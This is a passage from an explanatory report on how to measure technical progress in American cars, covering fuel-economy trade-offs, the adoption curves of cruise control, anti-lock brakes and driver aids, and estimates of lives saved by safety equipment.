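| Acceleration, size and features | about 70% | 3.3 | about 3.5% |

The first two rows are the same because cars lost weight after 1975 while they gained power, and the effects on mileage roughly cancelled out. By 1980, where Knittel's data begin, cars had already lost much of that weight, so his comparison shows a large gap between possible and actual mileage. The measured rate of technical progress depends on the starting year and on what is held constant, so it can differ without the two researchers disagreeing about the cars.

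For 1980 to 2006, the years that both MacKenzie and Knittel cover, MacKenzie's broader definition gives a yearly fall in fuel use of 3.0 percent, against 1.9 percent for Knittel's. Which figure is better depends on the question. Knittel's is better for asking what a car of a given weight and power can do, and MacKenzie's for asking what it takes to provide a given level of room, comfort and speed.

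The broader estimate also depends on more guesswork. The weight calculation explains about 80 percent of the weight that cars lost between 1975 and 1982, but it doesn't reproduce the weight they gained after 2000. From 1975 to 1980, actual fuel savings were larger than the estimated potential, so either MacKenzie underestimated progress in those years or carmakers sacrificed something he didn't track. His figures also cover only cars, not the SUVs and pickups that replaced many of them.

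### Was the progress steady?

The next table converts the year effects in Knittel's preferred regression into average yearly gains in miles per gallon at constant weight and power.

| Period | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 1985–1990 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1990–1995 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 1995–2000 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 2000–2006 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The frontier moved forward in every period, even during the long decline in average mileage. In this respect it is closer to exponential improvement than average mileage is.

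The yearly percentage was far from constant, though, and neither column shows accelerating improvement. For cars, the percentage was nearly four times as high in the early 1980s as in the late 1990s. For trucks, it fell and then recovered.

*Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009* (MacKenzie and Heywood, 2015) found a similar slowdown with the broader definition. Fuel use per mile could have fallen by 5 percent a year from 1975 to 1990, but by only 2.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2009. Carmakers turned about 80 percent of the potential saving into an actual saving in the first period, but only 34 percent in the second.

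Part of the early burst can't be repeated because it came from changes that nearly every car now has. Front-wheel drive saved weight, as did the unibody, a design in which the body carries the load without a separate frame. *Fuel economy improvements in US climate commitment on par with 1970s gains* (2015), a University of Washington release on the paper, quotes the researcher as saying that such changes look like "low-hanging fruit" in retrospect, "but that doesn't mean they were easy."

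More recent data suggest that the frontier has kept moving at about its earlier pace. In *Attribute Production and Biased Technical Change in Automobiles*, Watten and Anderson (2025) studied American households' vehicles from 1995 to 2017 and found that technical change had improved size, acceleration and fuel economy together.

The EPA averages allow a rough extension to 2024. Between 2004 and 2024, leaving out plug-in cars, fuel economy rose 33 percent and horsepower 16 percent. With Knittel's trade-off for power, that is a shift of about 38 percent, or 1.6 percent a year, and slightly more after allowing for added weight. The same correction can cover the whole record from 1975 to 2024, this time with plug-in cars included:

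(27.2 / 13.1) × (4,354 / 4,060)^0.419 × (258 / 137)^0.262 ≈ 2.5

This averages 1.9 percent a year over 49 years, compared with 1.5 percent for mileage alone. The calculation is only approximate because it assumes that trade-offs in cars from 1980 to 2006 hold for all vehicles, including electric ones. Correcting for weight and power shortens the doubling time from about 47 years to about 37.

### Did fuel prices and standards speed up progress?

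Progress was fastest when fuel was expensive and the government was tightening fuel-economy standards. The standard for cars rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 mpg in 1985. Knittel found that a doubling of the gasoline price was associated with a yearly rate of progress for cars about 2 percentage points higher, and a 10 percent tightening of the standard with a rate about 1 point higher.

He warned against reading too much into this. The comparison uses 26 yearly values, and prices and standards were high or rising at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The result for standards was only marginally significant, and he found no clear effect of standards for light trucks.

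MacKenzie ran a sharper test of the standards by comparing manufacturers. If standards force makers to improve their technology, the companies furthest below the next year's requirement should improve fastest. He followed 29 groups of cars from 1978 to 2008 and found little or no sign of this. One version of the test showed an effect for the three big Detroit companies, but the other versions didn't. Higher fuel prices seemed to help, though that evidence was also weak. Makers plan their models several years ahead, so a test based only on the next year's requirement could miss a real effect.

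Standards can also raise mileage without speeding up technical progress, if carmakers meet them by limiting weight and power. Earlier research that MacKenzie cites found that standards affected mileage more than fuel prices did in the first twelve years of the programme. For the later period, Watten and Anderson judged efficiency standards "largely ineffective". Their data start in 1995, during the long freeze in the standard for cars, so both findings may be right. They also found that rising gasoline prices improved efficiency, but that growing demand for size and acceleration offset the gain.

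Prices and rules in other countries also affect American cars, because manufacturers sell nearly identical models in many countries. Ito, Sallee and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Policy Spillovers* that a Japanese subsidy for economical cars substantially improved fuel economy in the United States. A study of American policy alone would count those improvements as unexplained technical progress.

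## How did cruise control, anti-lock braking and later driver aids become ordinary equipment?

Cruise control and anti-lock brakes add nothing to miles per gallon or horsepower, and they are not included in Knittel's frontier. But much of the difference between Dally's 1964 car and his 2010 car is equipment of this kind. How quickly it arrived depends on whether one counts from its invention, its first sale or the year when most drivers had it, and for cruise control those dates are decades apart.

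### Cruise control

Ralph Teetor, a blind American engineer, had a friend and patent attorney who kept speeding up and slowing down while driving. According to Penn Engineering, this annoyed Teetor so much that he spent ten years considering how to control a car's speed automatically. He applied for his first patent in 1948, according to Today I Found Out's *The Blind Man Who Invented Cruise Control*, and received it in August 1950.

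Teetor's early device couldn't hold a speed. According to 99% Invisible's *Speed Lock*, the driver chose a speed on the dashboard, and a governor pushed back on the gas pedal if the car went faster. The working model of 1949 still had no speed lock, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Sightless Visionary Who Invented Cruise Control* quotes a relative who recalled that Teetor worried about drivers falling asleep. He later added a motor that kept the car at the chosen speed until the driver tapped the brake.

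Chrysler offered cruise control on three of its 1958 models as "Auto-Pilot". Cadillac introduced the name "Cruise Control" in 1959, according to Gale, and by 1960 the device was standard on all Cadillacs. Much earlier, governors had used the same principle to regulate the speed of steam engines and some early cars.

Cruise control is a feedback loop, which measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Chrysler's system measured speed from the rotation of the driveshaft and moved the throttle cable with an electromagnet. A typical modern controller uses a rule like this:

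throttle = base setting + K₁ × (set speed − actual speed) + K₂ × (sum of past differences)

Suppose a hill requires 10 percentage points more throttle, and the K₁ term adds 5 points for every mile per hour below the set speed. With K₁ alone, the car would settle 2 miles per hour below the set speed, because a smaller gap would add less than the 10 points needed. The K₂ term keeps growing while any gap remains, so it brings the car back to the set speed.

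Electronic controllers replaced the early mechanisms from the 1970s. Once carmakers also replaced the throttle cable with an electric motor, cruise control needed little more than buttons and software.

Adaptive cruise control adds a second loop, which controls the distance to the car ahead. WardsAuto's *It's All About Trust* (2004) describes a radar or laser sensor behind the grille that works with the throttle and brakes to keep a comfortable gap. Mercedes-Benz began selling a radar version in 1999. The parts have since become cheap enough for a student project. In *Feedback Control and Vehicle Dynamics in an Adaptive Cruise Control System*, Crapo set out to build a prototype for an older car, using a laser distance sensor and a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer.

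### Anti-lock brakes and their descendants

A braked wheel turns more slowly than the car moves. Engineers measure the difference as slip:

slip = (car speed − wheel speed) / car speed

Slip is 0 for a wheel that rolls freely and 1 for a locked wheel. On most hard surfaces a tyre grips best at a slip of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At 60 miles per hour and a slip of 0.15, the wheel turns as if the car were travelling at 51. If the driver brakes harder, the wheel can lock within a fraction of a second, and a car with locked front wheels doesn't respond to steering.

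An anti-lock system has a speed sensor at each wheel. When one wheel slows far more abruptly than the car could, the controller closes a valve to stop brake pressure from rising. If the wheel keeps slowing, the controller opens another valve to release pressure, then restores it as the wheel picks up speed. The cycle repeats several times a second, and the driver feels the pedal pulse.

Aircraft had anti-lock brakes before cars did. The British company Dunlop developed a mechanical system for aircraft in the early 1950s. The Jensen FF, a British sports car built in very small numbers, used a version of it from 1966. Chrysler offered an electronic system for all four wheels on its 1971 Imperial, but dropped it after a few years. The lasting design came from the German supplier Bosch, whose system Mercedes-Benz began selling in 1978.

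Bosch's anti-lock brake controllers used digital electronics, which could process signals from several wheels quickly and reliably. As progress in computing made chips cheaper, the controllers became cheaper too, and carmakers could afford to fit them in ordinary cars.

The valves, pump and sensors also had other uses. Electronic stability control adds sensors for the steering angle and the car's rotation. If the car starts to spin or to plough straight on in a bend, the system brakes individual wheels to turn it back towards the course the driver is steering. Automatic emergency braking adds sensors that monitor the road ahead. Mazda's version uses a radar or laser sensor to monitor the distance to the next vehicle, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American nonprofit that analyses insurance data. The system warns the driver of a possible collision and brakes if one is imminent.

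Federal rules in the United States have required stability control on new light vehicles since September 2011. Stability control needs anti-lock hardware, so the rule in effect made anti-lock brakes compulsory too. The European Union phased in a similar requirement between 2011 and 2014. The United States had already required anti-lock brakes on new heavy truck tractors from 1997.

### From first sale to half of new cars

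An adoption curve plots the share of cars that have a feature against the year. Most such curves are S-curves, and researchers often describe them with the logistic function:

share = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the year the share reaches 50 percent, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The share rises fastest at t₀, at a rate of 25k percentage points a year.

According to WardsAuto, 35 percent of new American cars had cruise control in 1977 and 86 percent had it in 2003. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate (k) of 0.094 per year and reaches 50 percent in about 1984, 26 years after Chrysler first sold cruise control. At its steepest, the curve rises by 2.3 percentage points a year.

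Automatic emergency braking spread much faster than cruise control. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) has the best figures for new vehicles. It comes from PARTS, a partnership between the government and nine carmakers with about 80 percent of the American market. Front automatic braking rose from 4 percent of these carmakers' vehicles in model year 2015 to 94 percent in 2023. It passed 50 percent between 2018 and 2019, about 13 years after it was introduced. The corresponding logistic curve rises by 18.5 percentage points a year at its steepest, eight times as fast as the curve for cruise control.

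Adaptive cruise control spread more slowly. Mercedes introduced its radar version in 1999, and the technology reached half of the same carmakers' new vehicles in 2020. That 21-year gap was not much shorter than the one for ordinary cruise control.

The EPA charts how seven engine and transmission technologies spread through new passenger cars. On average, they took about 15 to 20 years to go from their first significant use, usually a share of about 1 percent, to their highest share. Fuel injection, for example, went from 4 percent of new vehicles in 1975 to 98 percent in 1990.

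That average can make car makers look slower than they are. The industry took just over 20 years to bring variable valve timing to 80 percent, but several manufacturers got from introduction to 80 percent much faster. They started in different years, which stretched the curve for the whole industry.

The EPA also chose technologies that had already become widespread, so the chart is weak evidence of how likely a new feature is to catch on. Some features spread and then decline. Six-speed transmissions peaked at 60 percent of new vehicles in 2013 and fell to 8 percent by 2024, as transmissions with more gears replaced them.

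### From new cars to all cars

Most drivers do not own a new car, so a feature takes far longer to become common among all cars on the road than among new ones. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combines records of each model's equipment with vehicle registrations and projects them forward. The table combines its figures with forecasts for 2029 from the 2025 edition, as quoted by the National Safety Council, a nonprofit.

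| Feature | First model year | Share of vehicles on the road, 2023 | Forecast share, 2029 | Forecast year for 95% | Years from introduction to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 80% | – | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 47% | 68% | 2043 | 48 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 57% | 78% | 2040 | 38 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | 7% | 16% | after 2050 | more than 46 |
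| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 28% | 54% | 2045 | 40 |
| Front automatic braking | 2006 | 28% | 55% | 2045 | 39 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 30% | 56% | 2045 | 38 |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | – | 2046 | 35 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | 2014 | 5% | 24% | after 2050 | more than 36 |

The figures for stability control include every vehicle that offered it, even as an option. For the other features, the institute estimated how many buyers took the option. Front automatic braking was standard on 20.6 percent of the vehicles on the road in 2023 and optional on another 15.7 percent. About 27.5 percent had it, so buyers had evidently taken the option less than half the time.

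Driver aids take a long time to reach most cars on the road, mainly because old cars stay in use. In 2023, 94 percent of the new vehicles in the PARTS data had front automatic braking, compared with 28 percent of vehicles on the road. Twelve years after the law required stability control on new vehicles, a fifth of the vehicles on the road were still models that had never offered it.

The institute's forecasts have held up fairly well so far, but its dates have tended to move later. In 2017, Automotive Fleet reported that the institute expected front automatic braking to reach 95 percent in 2045, and the 2024 edition gives the same year. The date for rear cameras is now one year later, and the date for blind spot monitoring is two years later. The forecast for stability control has moved further, from 34 years between introduction and 95 percent in an early edition, which Automotive Fleet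 also covered, to 39 years in the 2024 edition.

The choice of date also changes the comparison between Dally's two cars. Chrysler had been selling cruise control for six years when the older car was built, so a list of first sales would show no progress in cruise control between 1964 and 2010. Over that period, though, it went from a luxury option to something nearly every new car had.

### Do newer features spread faster?

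Zoepf and Heywood (2012), in *Characterizations of Deployment Rates in Automotive Technology*, fitted logistic curves to the deployment of a wide variety of car features. They found that the time from a feature's first production to its fastest growth had fallen exponentially, to about ten years.

The next table uses later features for a rough check. For each feature, it lists the introduction date from the Highway Loss Data Institute and the model year with the largest rise in the PARTS data.

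| Feature | Introduced | Largest yearly rise in new vehicles | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 2017 (16 points) | 12 |
| Front automatic braking | 2006 | 2019 (17 points) | 13 |
| Blind spot warning | 2007 | 2019 (11 points) | 12 |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | 2011 | 2019 (19 points) | 8 |
| Lane centering | 2014 | 2020 (15 points) | 6 |

These times average close to ten years, and they get shorter. But the two features with the shortest times extend older ones. A car that already brakes for other vehicles has most of the equipment it needs to brake for pedestrians, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from counting an extension as a new feature.

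The comparison also favours recent features, because the slow ones among them have not yet reached their fastest growth and so are missing from the table. Curve-adaptive headlights, for example, were standard on 15 percent of new model lines in both 2015 and 2023, with a dip in between.

Adoption across all cars on the road shows little sign of speeding up. Most features in the institute's forecasts take 35 to 40 years to reach 95 percent of those cars, whether the features date from 1995 or 2011. Americans are keeping their cars longer, which offsets some of the faster spread among new cars. The average age of a passenger vehicle has risen by about 10 percent in ten years, to 12.8 years, according to the National Safety Council.

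Regulation may speed the spread of new equipment, but its effect is hard to isolate. Zoepf and Heywood found that required safety and emissions equipment spread faster than optional features, but saw no clear causal link between an early requirement and rapid growth. Regulators may choose equipment that was ready to spread anyway.

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all their vehicles by 2022, and PARTS calls the agreement instrumental in the feature's quick rise. Yet automatic high beams, which the agreement did not cover, rose almost as steeply, from 7.5 to 90 percent. The two features can share a camera, so the agreement may have helped both, or both may have spread because cameras got cheaper.

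Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires most manufacturers to fit automatic emergency braking by September 2029, by which time the feature will have been nearly universal on new cars for years. The rule can still improve how well the systems work, but adoption figures wouldn't show that improvement, because PARTS let manufacturers decide which vehicles counted as having each feature and didn't test performance.

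### Hands-free driving and driverless taxis

A car with both adaptive cruise control and lane centering can steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, but the driver must supervise it constantly. PARTS found this combination on 34 percent of new vehicles in model year 2023, up from 1 percent in 2017. Those figures include both hands-on versions and versions that let the driver take both hands off the wheel, so the hands-free share alone must be smaller.

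Few cars on the road have such systems yet. The Highway Loss Data Institute forecasts that only 24 percent of American vehicles will have even the basic combination by 2029, 15 years after its introduction.

Driverless taxis are commercially available but far from general use. In July 2025, vehicles that reduce or remove the driver's responsibility operated mostly as services in selected cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Operators had announced plans for more cities, so the list has probably grown as of late 2026.

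Forecasts based on private cars may not apply to these taxis. A passenger can use one without buying a new car, so adoption doesn't depend on 12-year-old vehicles wearing out. But an operator has to launch city by city, while a car maker can add lane centering to a model nationwide in one year.

In the mid-1950s, Popular Mechanics wrote that Teetor's cruise control took drivers "several miles farther down the road to automatic pilots for cars". Driverless taxis began carrying paying passengers more than 60 years later, and their adoption is still at an early stage.

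### Why a list of features is not a rate

Counting new equipment makes progress look rapid. In the PARTS data, adding up the shares of new vehicles with each of the 14 features gives the average number of features per new vehicle. That average rose from 0.74 in 2015 to 9.52 in 2023, or 38 percent a year, which is close to the pace of Moore's law.

The next table shows what happens to that rate when the list changes and the cars stay the same.

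| What the count includes | Features per new vehicle, 2015 | Features per new vehicle, 2023 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 PARTS features | 0.74 | 9.52 | 38% |
| The same features merged into five groups | 0.63 | 4.18 | 27% |
| All 14, plus 20 older features that every car has | 20.74 | 29.52 | 4.5% |
| All 14, plus 100 older features that every car has | 100.74 | 109.52 | 1.0% |

The five groups are front collisions, blind spots, lane keeping, driving control and lighting. Each group is assigned the share of its most common feature. Merging features into groups matters because the full list counts some equipment more than once. For example, pedestrian warnings and automatic braking for pedestrians are separate entries, but exactly the same number of vehicles had each from 2018 onwards. A car with adaptive cruise control and lane centering can also score a third point for having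 both.

The choice of which older features to count affects the growth rate even more. Seat belts, headlights and windscreen wipers are features too, and nobody has a rule for how many of them to include. Leaving out everything cars already had makes the count start near zero, and that alone makes its growth rate very high.

Lists also change between editions. PARTS tracked five features in its 2021 report and 14 in the next, although carmakers were already selling all 14 by model year 2020. Comparing the lengths of the two lists would therefore wrongly suggest that the number of driver aids had nearly tripled in three years.

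Even on an agreed list, the features have no common unit of value. Automatic high beams and automatic emergency braking each count as one feature, though few people would consider them equally valuable.

One way to measure the equipment added to cars is by weight. In *Automotive Features*, Zoepf (2011) quotes a comparison between a 2008 Audi A4 and a 2006 Mazda3 of almost the same size and acceleration. The Audi had much more equipment and weighed about 345 kg more, a difference that the original researcher attributed mainly to its features. However, the Audi also had four-wheel drive and a more powerful engine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the weight of the added features. For American cars in general, Zoepf found that safety equipment, emissions controls and optional features together weighed about as much as the weight cars had gained over 30 years.

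Weight reflects the materials and fuel a feature requires, but not its benefit to the driver. If engineers halved the weight of an anti-lock unit, a count by weight would record the improvement as a loss. Prices come closer to measuring what buyers think a feature is worth. The Audi's list price was $28,900 and the Mazda's was $17,600, though some of that difference was due to the Audi brand.

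## How much safer have cars become, and how much of that is due to added features?

Different kinds of safety equipment can be compared by the number of deaths and injuries they prevent. The longest record is of deaths on American roads per 100 million miles driven. The rate was 18.65 in 1923, the first year with an estimate of miles driven, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. By 2025 it had fallen 94 percent, to 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

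| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles, start | End | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–1966 | 18.65 | 5.5 | −2.8% |
| 1966–1999 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −3.9% |
| 1999–2014 | 1.5 | 1.08 | −2.2% |
| 2014–2021 | 1.08 | 1.38 | +3.6% |
| 2021–2025 | 1.38 | 1.10 | −5.5% |
| 1923–2025 | 18.65 | 1.10 | −2.7% |

The values for 1966 and 1999 come from Heavy Duty Trucking, and the later values come from NHTSA. The Council counts more deaths than NHTSA, partly because it includes those in driveways and car parks. Its rate for 2021 was 1.50, compared with NHTSA's 1.38. Over a century, however, this difference changes the average yearly fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

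The fall in deaths per mile has been closer to exponential than the improvement in fuel economy. A curve that starts in 1923 and falls by 2.7 percent a year, halving every 25 years, gives a rate of 5.7 for 1966, when the actual rate was 5.5. The fit is worse for 1999, when the curve gives 2.3 and the actual rate was 1.5. That error is modest for a series that fell seventeenfold, but readings so far apart would not show any shorter swings.

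In percentage terms, the fall was faster in the three decades after 1966 than in the four before, although three-quarters of the absolute fall came before 1966. The first federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968, so someone looking only at the absolute fall might conclude that the standards contributed little.

The decline stopped in 2014, when the rate reached a record low of 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate rose to 1.19 in 2016, fell to 1.11 by 2019, and rose sharply to 1.34 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Deaths have fallen year over year in every quarter since the spring of 2022. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports NHTSA's estimate of 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, down from 1.05 a year before. If the second half improves by the same proportion, the rate for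 2026 will be about 1.07, just below the 2014 record.

American roads are therefore hardly safer than they were twelve years ago, although automatic braking became nearly universal on new vehicles during that time. Either the new equipment prevented few deaths, or something else got worse at the same time.

### How much of the fall is due to the vehicles?

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a 2015 conference paper by Kahane, estimates how many people would have died if vehicles had kept their 1960 equipment and nobody had worn a seat belt. Kahane, who had evaluated safety features at NHTSA for many years, built the model from the agency's estimates for each feature.

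His example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 equipment. A steering column that absorbs energy cuts such deaths by 12.1 percent, a three-point seat belt cuts the remainder by 42 percent, and a frontal air bag cuts what is left by 25.3 percent:

1,000 × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 381

The model runs this calculation backwards. If the records show 381 deaths of belted drivers in cars with all three features, it estimates that the features saved another 619. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith", since nobody can identify the 619. The order in which the model removes the features changes the share credited to each one, but not the total.

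By this method, vehicle safety equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the total, energy-absorbing steering assemblies for 79,989 and frontal air bags for 42,856. With the same driver, mileage and roads, an occupant's risk of death was 56 percent lower in the average vehicle on the road in 2012 than in the average vehicle on the road in 1960.

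That is a fall of 1.6 percent a year, but the rate varied widely. In Kahane's yearly figures, the risk fell by 0.8 percent a year from 1967 to 1984, 3.4 percent from 1984 to 1988, 2.0 percent from 1988 to 2000, and 2.4 percent from 2000 to 2012. Apart from the faster fall in the 1980s, the improvement seems to have accelerated, which is rare among measures of cars.

The burst came mostly from new state laws that required people to wear the seat belts most cars already had, rather than from new equipment. The number of lives saved each year more than doubled, from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. A list of features would date the seat belt to the 1960s, when it saved very few people because few wore it.

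Deaths per mile fell by more than the equipment can explain. According to Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*, the death rate for occupants of cars and light trucks dropped 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. If better equipment and greater belt use reduced the rate to 44 percent of its 1960 level, everything else must have reduced it to 43 percent of what remained:

0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19

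Equipment and all other factors therefore contributed about equally. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives that equipment saved in 2012, so equipment that works without occupants buckling up explains very roughly a fifth of the total improvement.

"Everything else" includes less drunk driving, safer roads, better emergency care and changes in the mix of vehicles. Kahane's model leaves these out, so it can't divide the remaining half among them. It also leaves out who is driving, which mattered a good deal in the 1960s and 1970s. Deaths rose in the 1960s as the baby boomers reached driving age, and eased in the 1970s as they turned 25, when drivers have far fewer fatal crashes than teenagers do. Drunk driving is still a large cause of deaths. Potter reports 11,904 deaths in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver in 2024, about 30 percent of the total.

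The estimate of 613,501 lives saved also assumes that without the equipment, everyone would have driven the same way and bought the same vehicles. Kahane doubts this. He writes that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have avoided driving at the riskiest hours.

### Anti-lock brakes on the test track

Kahane's list of life-saving technologies does not include anti-lock brakes. The model includes a feature only if NHTSA has found a statistically significant reduction in deaths, and it found no such reduction for anti-lock brakes, although they had performed very well in track tests.

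Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel anti-lock brakes in Ohio, with the system switched on and off. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarises the results. In 494 straight-line emergency stops with the system on, no vehicle turned sideways at all. With it off, vehicles turned at least slightly in about half the stops. When drivers braked hard in a curve or while changing lanes on a wet surface, every vehicle with the system on stayed on course.

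The change in stopping distance depended on the surface. The median distance was 5 percent shorter on dry concrete, 14 percent shorter on wet asphalt or concrete, and 43 percent shorter on a wet road sealant that is unusually slippery under a locked wheel. On gravel it was 28 percent longer, because locked wheels push up a wedge of stones that helps stop the car.

In 1991, Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring anti-lock brakes. The agency compared fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 and found that cars with the system had 24 percent fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads and 27 percent fewer with pedestrians, cyclists, trains and animals. Unexpectedly, they also had 28 percent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. The effects nearly cancelled out, and in 1996 NHTSA shelved the proposed requirement.

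Insurers' researchers also found little benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute found a negligible difference in claims between 1992 models with the system and the same models from 1991 without it. Its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found the same 28 percent rise in run-off-road deaths for 1993 to 1995, with little effect on fatal crashes overall. In 2001 it reported that the rise was no longer statistically significant for 1996 to 1998, but it still found no significant overall effect.

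### The long-term evaluation

Those studies used only a few years of data. Kahane and Dang used data from 1995 to 2007 on 60 car models that had gained or lost anti-lock brakes from one year to the next, or nearly so. They compared the two model years before each change with the two after it, so that the cars were otherwise similar. About 7 percent of the cars in one group had anti-lock brakes, compared with 88 percent in the other.

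Comparing total crashes would have been misleading, because the two groups didn't cover the same number of miles. Kahane and Dang therefore used a control group of crashes that brakes could hardly have affected, such as those in which another driver hit a stationary car. They asked whether other crashes became less common relative to these. They also adjusted for air bags, which many models gained at about the same time. For fatal crashes of cars, the result was:

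1 − (14,542 / 5,808) / (13,809 / 5,467) ≈ 0.9%

The first ratio is for the cars that mostly had anti-lock brakes, and the second is for those that mostly didn't. In each ratio, the first figure is the number of crashes that the brakes might have affected, and the second is the number of control crashes. Without the adjustment for air bags, the apparent reduction would have been 2.7 percent.

The next table shows the estimated change in crashes when a vehicle goes from no anti-lock brakes to four-wheel anti-lock brakes. Light trucks include SUVs, pickups and vans, and a minus sign means fewer crashes.

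| Type of crash | Fatal, cars | Fatal, light trucks | All crashes, cars | All crashes, light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% | −8% |
| Ran off the road | +9% | +6% | +1% | −11% |
| Ran off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% | +10% | +13% | −3% |
| Hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −14% | +8% | +42% |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% | +1% | −17% | −20% |
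| The same, on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% | +6% | −37% | −36% |

The system's overall effect on fatal car crashes could plausibly be anywhere from a 4 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase. This near-zero result combines large effects in opposite directions. Applying the percentage change for each crash type to the fatal crashes of the group of cars that mostly lacked the system implies about 430 more run-off-road crashes, 220 fewer collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and 245 fewer at-fault collisions with other vehicles.

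The brakes did prevent many less-serious crashes. Kahane and Dang put the cost of the brakes at about $382 per vehicle, or $6.5 billion a year for all new vehicles. They valued the damage and minor injuries avoided at $6.0 to $7.6 billion, so the brakes roughly paid for themselves even if they saved no lives.

Stopping tests measure how well a part works when an expert driver knows what is coming. Deaths also depend on how ordinary drivers react and on which kinds of crash kill people. How much progress anti-lock brakes represent therefore depends on the measure, since they shortened stopping distances on wet roads by 14 percent but had almost no effect on deaths.

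### Why did more cars run off the road?

Many early owners didn't know how to use anti-lock brakes. Drivers had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which defeats the system, and some lifted their foot when the pedal began to shake. From 1995, NHTSA, car makers and insurers ran a campaign to teach people to keep pressing. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes of cars shrank from 28 to 9 percent, which fits this explanation. The increase was about as large in newer cars as in older ones, so faults in the first systems are an unlikely cause.

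A 2002 study by Harless and Hoffer, as described by Kahane and Dang, found that the early problem with anti-lock brakes was almost entirely limited to drunk drivers. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers of cars with the brakes had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11 percent fewer. The excess among drinking drivers had disappeared by 1996 to 1998. Perhaps they took longer to learn how the brakes worked.

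The most contested explanation is risk compensation, the idea that people drive less carefully when they feel safer. The best-known evidence for it comes from a Munich taxi company in the 1980s, which had some cabs with anti-lock brakes and some without that were otherwise identical. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed the cabs for three years and found that those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, a difference that could have been due to chance. Observers posing as passengers also noted that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately.

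NHTSA tested American drivers in a simulator and tracked volunteers on the road, and found little sign of the same behaviour. Both findings may be right, since a taxi driver spends all day in the same car and soon learns what its brakes can do, while most private drivers seldom trigger the system. But risk compensation can't easily explain the whole American pattern. At-fault collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by more than a third, which wouldn't have happened if drivers had offset the benefit by braking later or following more closely.

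Part of the answer may be that anti-lock brakes keep a car steerable, so a panicking driver can steer it off the road. Kahane and Dang add that hard braking on a wet road uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a spin. That would explain why fatal side-on crashes into trees or poles increased the most, by 30 percent overall and 85 percent on wet, snowy or icy roads. But they concluded that they had no convincing explanation.

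### Stability control and automatic braking

Electronic stability control can stop the kind of spin that anti-lock brakes can't, and it works even if the driver isn't braking. NHTSA estimated in 2007 that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent in cars and 70 percent in light trucks, compared with the same models with anti-lock brakes alone. Kahane and Dang combined that estimate with their own for cars:

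1 − (1 + 0.09) × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 30%

Cars with both systems therefore have about 30 percent fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than cars with neither. Together, the two systems reduce fatal crashes of all kinds by 15 percent for cars and 27 percent for light trucks, and nearly all of that reduction is due to stability control. These figures come from crashes up to 2004, when stability control was still fairly new.

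Electronic stability control saved more lives as it spread to more vehicles. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* puts the lives saved at 896 in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015. But deaths per 100 million vehicle miles rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.15 in 2015, so other causes must have outweighed the gain.

Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes, but mostly rear-end collisions, which are seldom fatal. In a 2017 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Jessica Cicchino found that vehicles with automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as the same models without them.

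Potter reports that NHTSA expects its automatic braking rule to prevent 24,000 injuries but only 362 deaths once it has taken full effect. If those are yearly figures, the lives saved equal about 1 percent of road deaths in 2025. The forecast counts only what the rule adds to the systems carmakers already fit, so automatic braking's total effect is probably larger. NHTSA has delayed the deadline for complying by two years, to 2031 for most manufacturers.

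### Are driverless taxis safer than human drivers?

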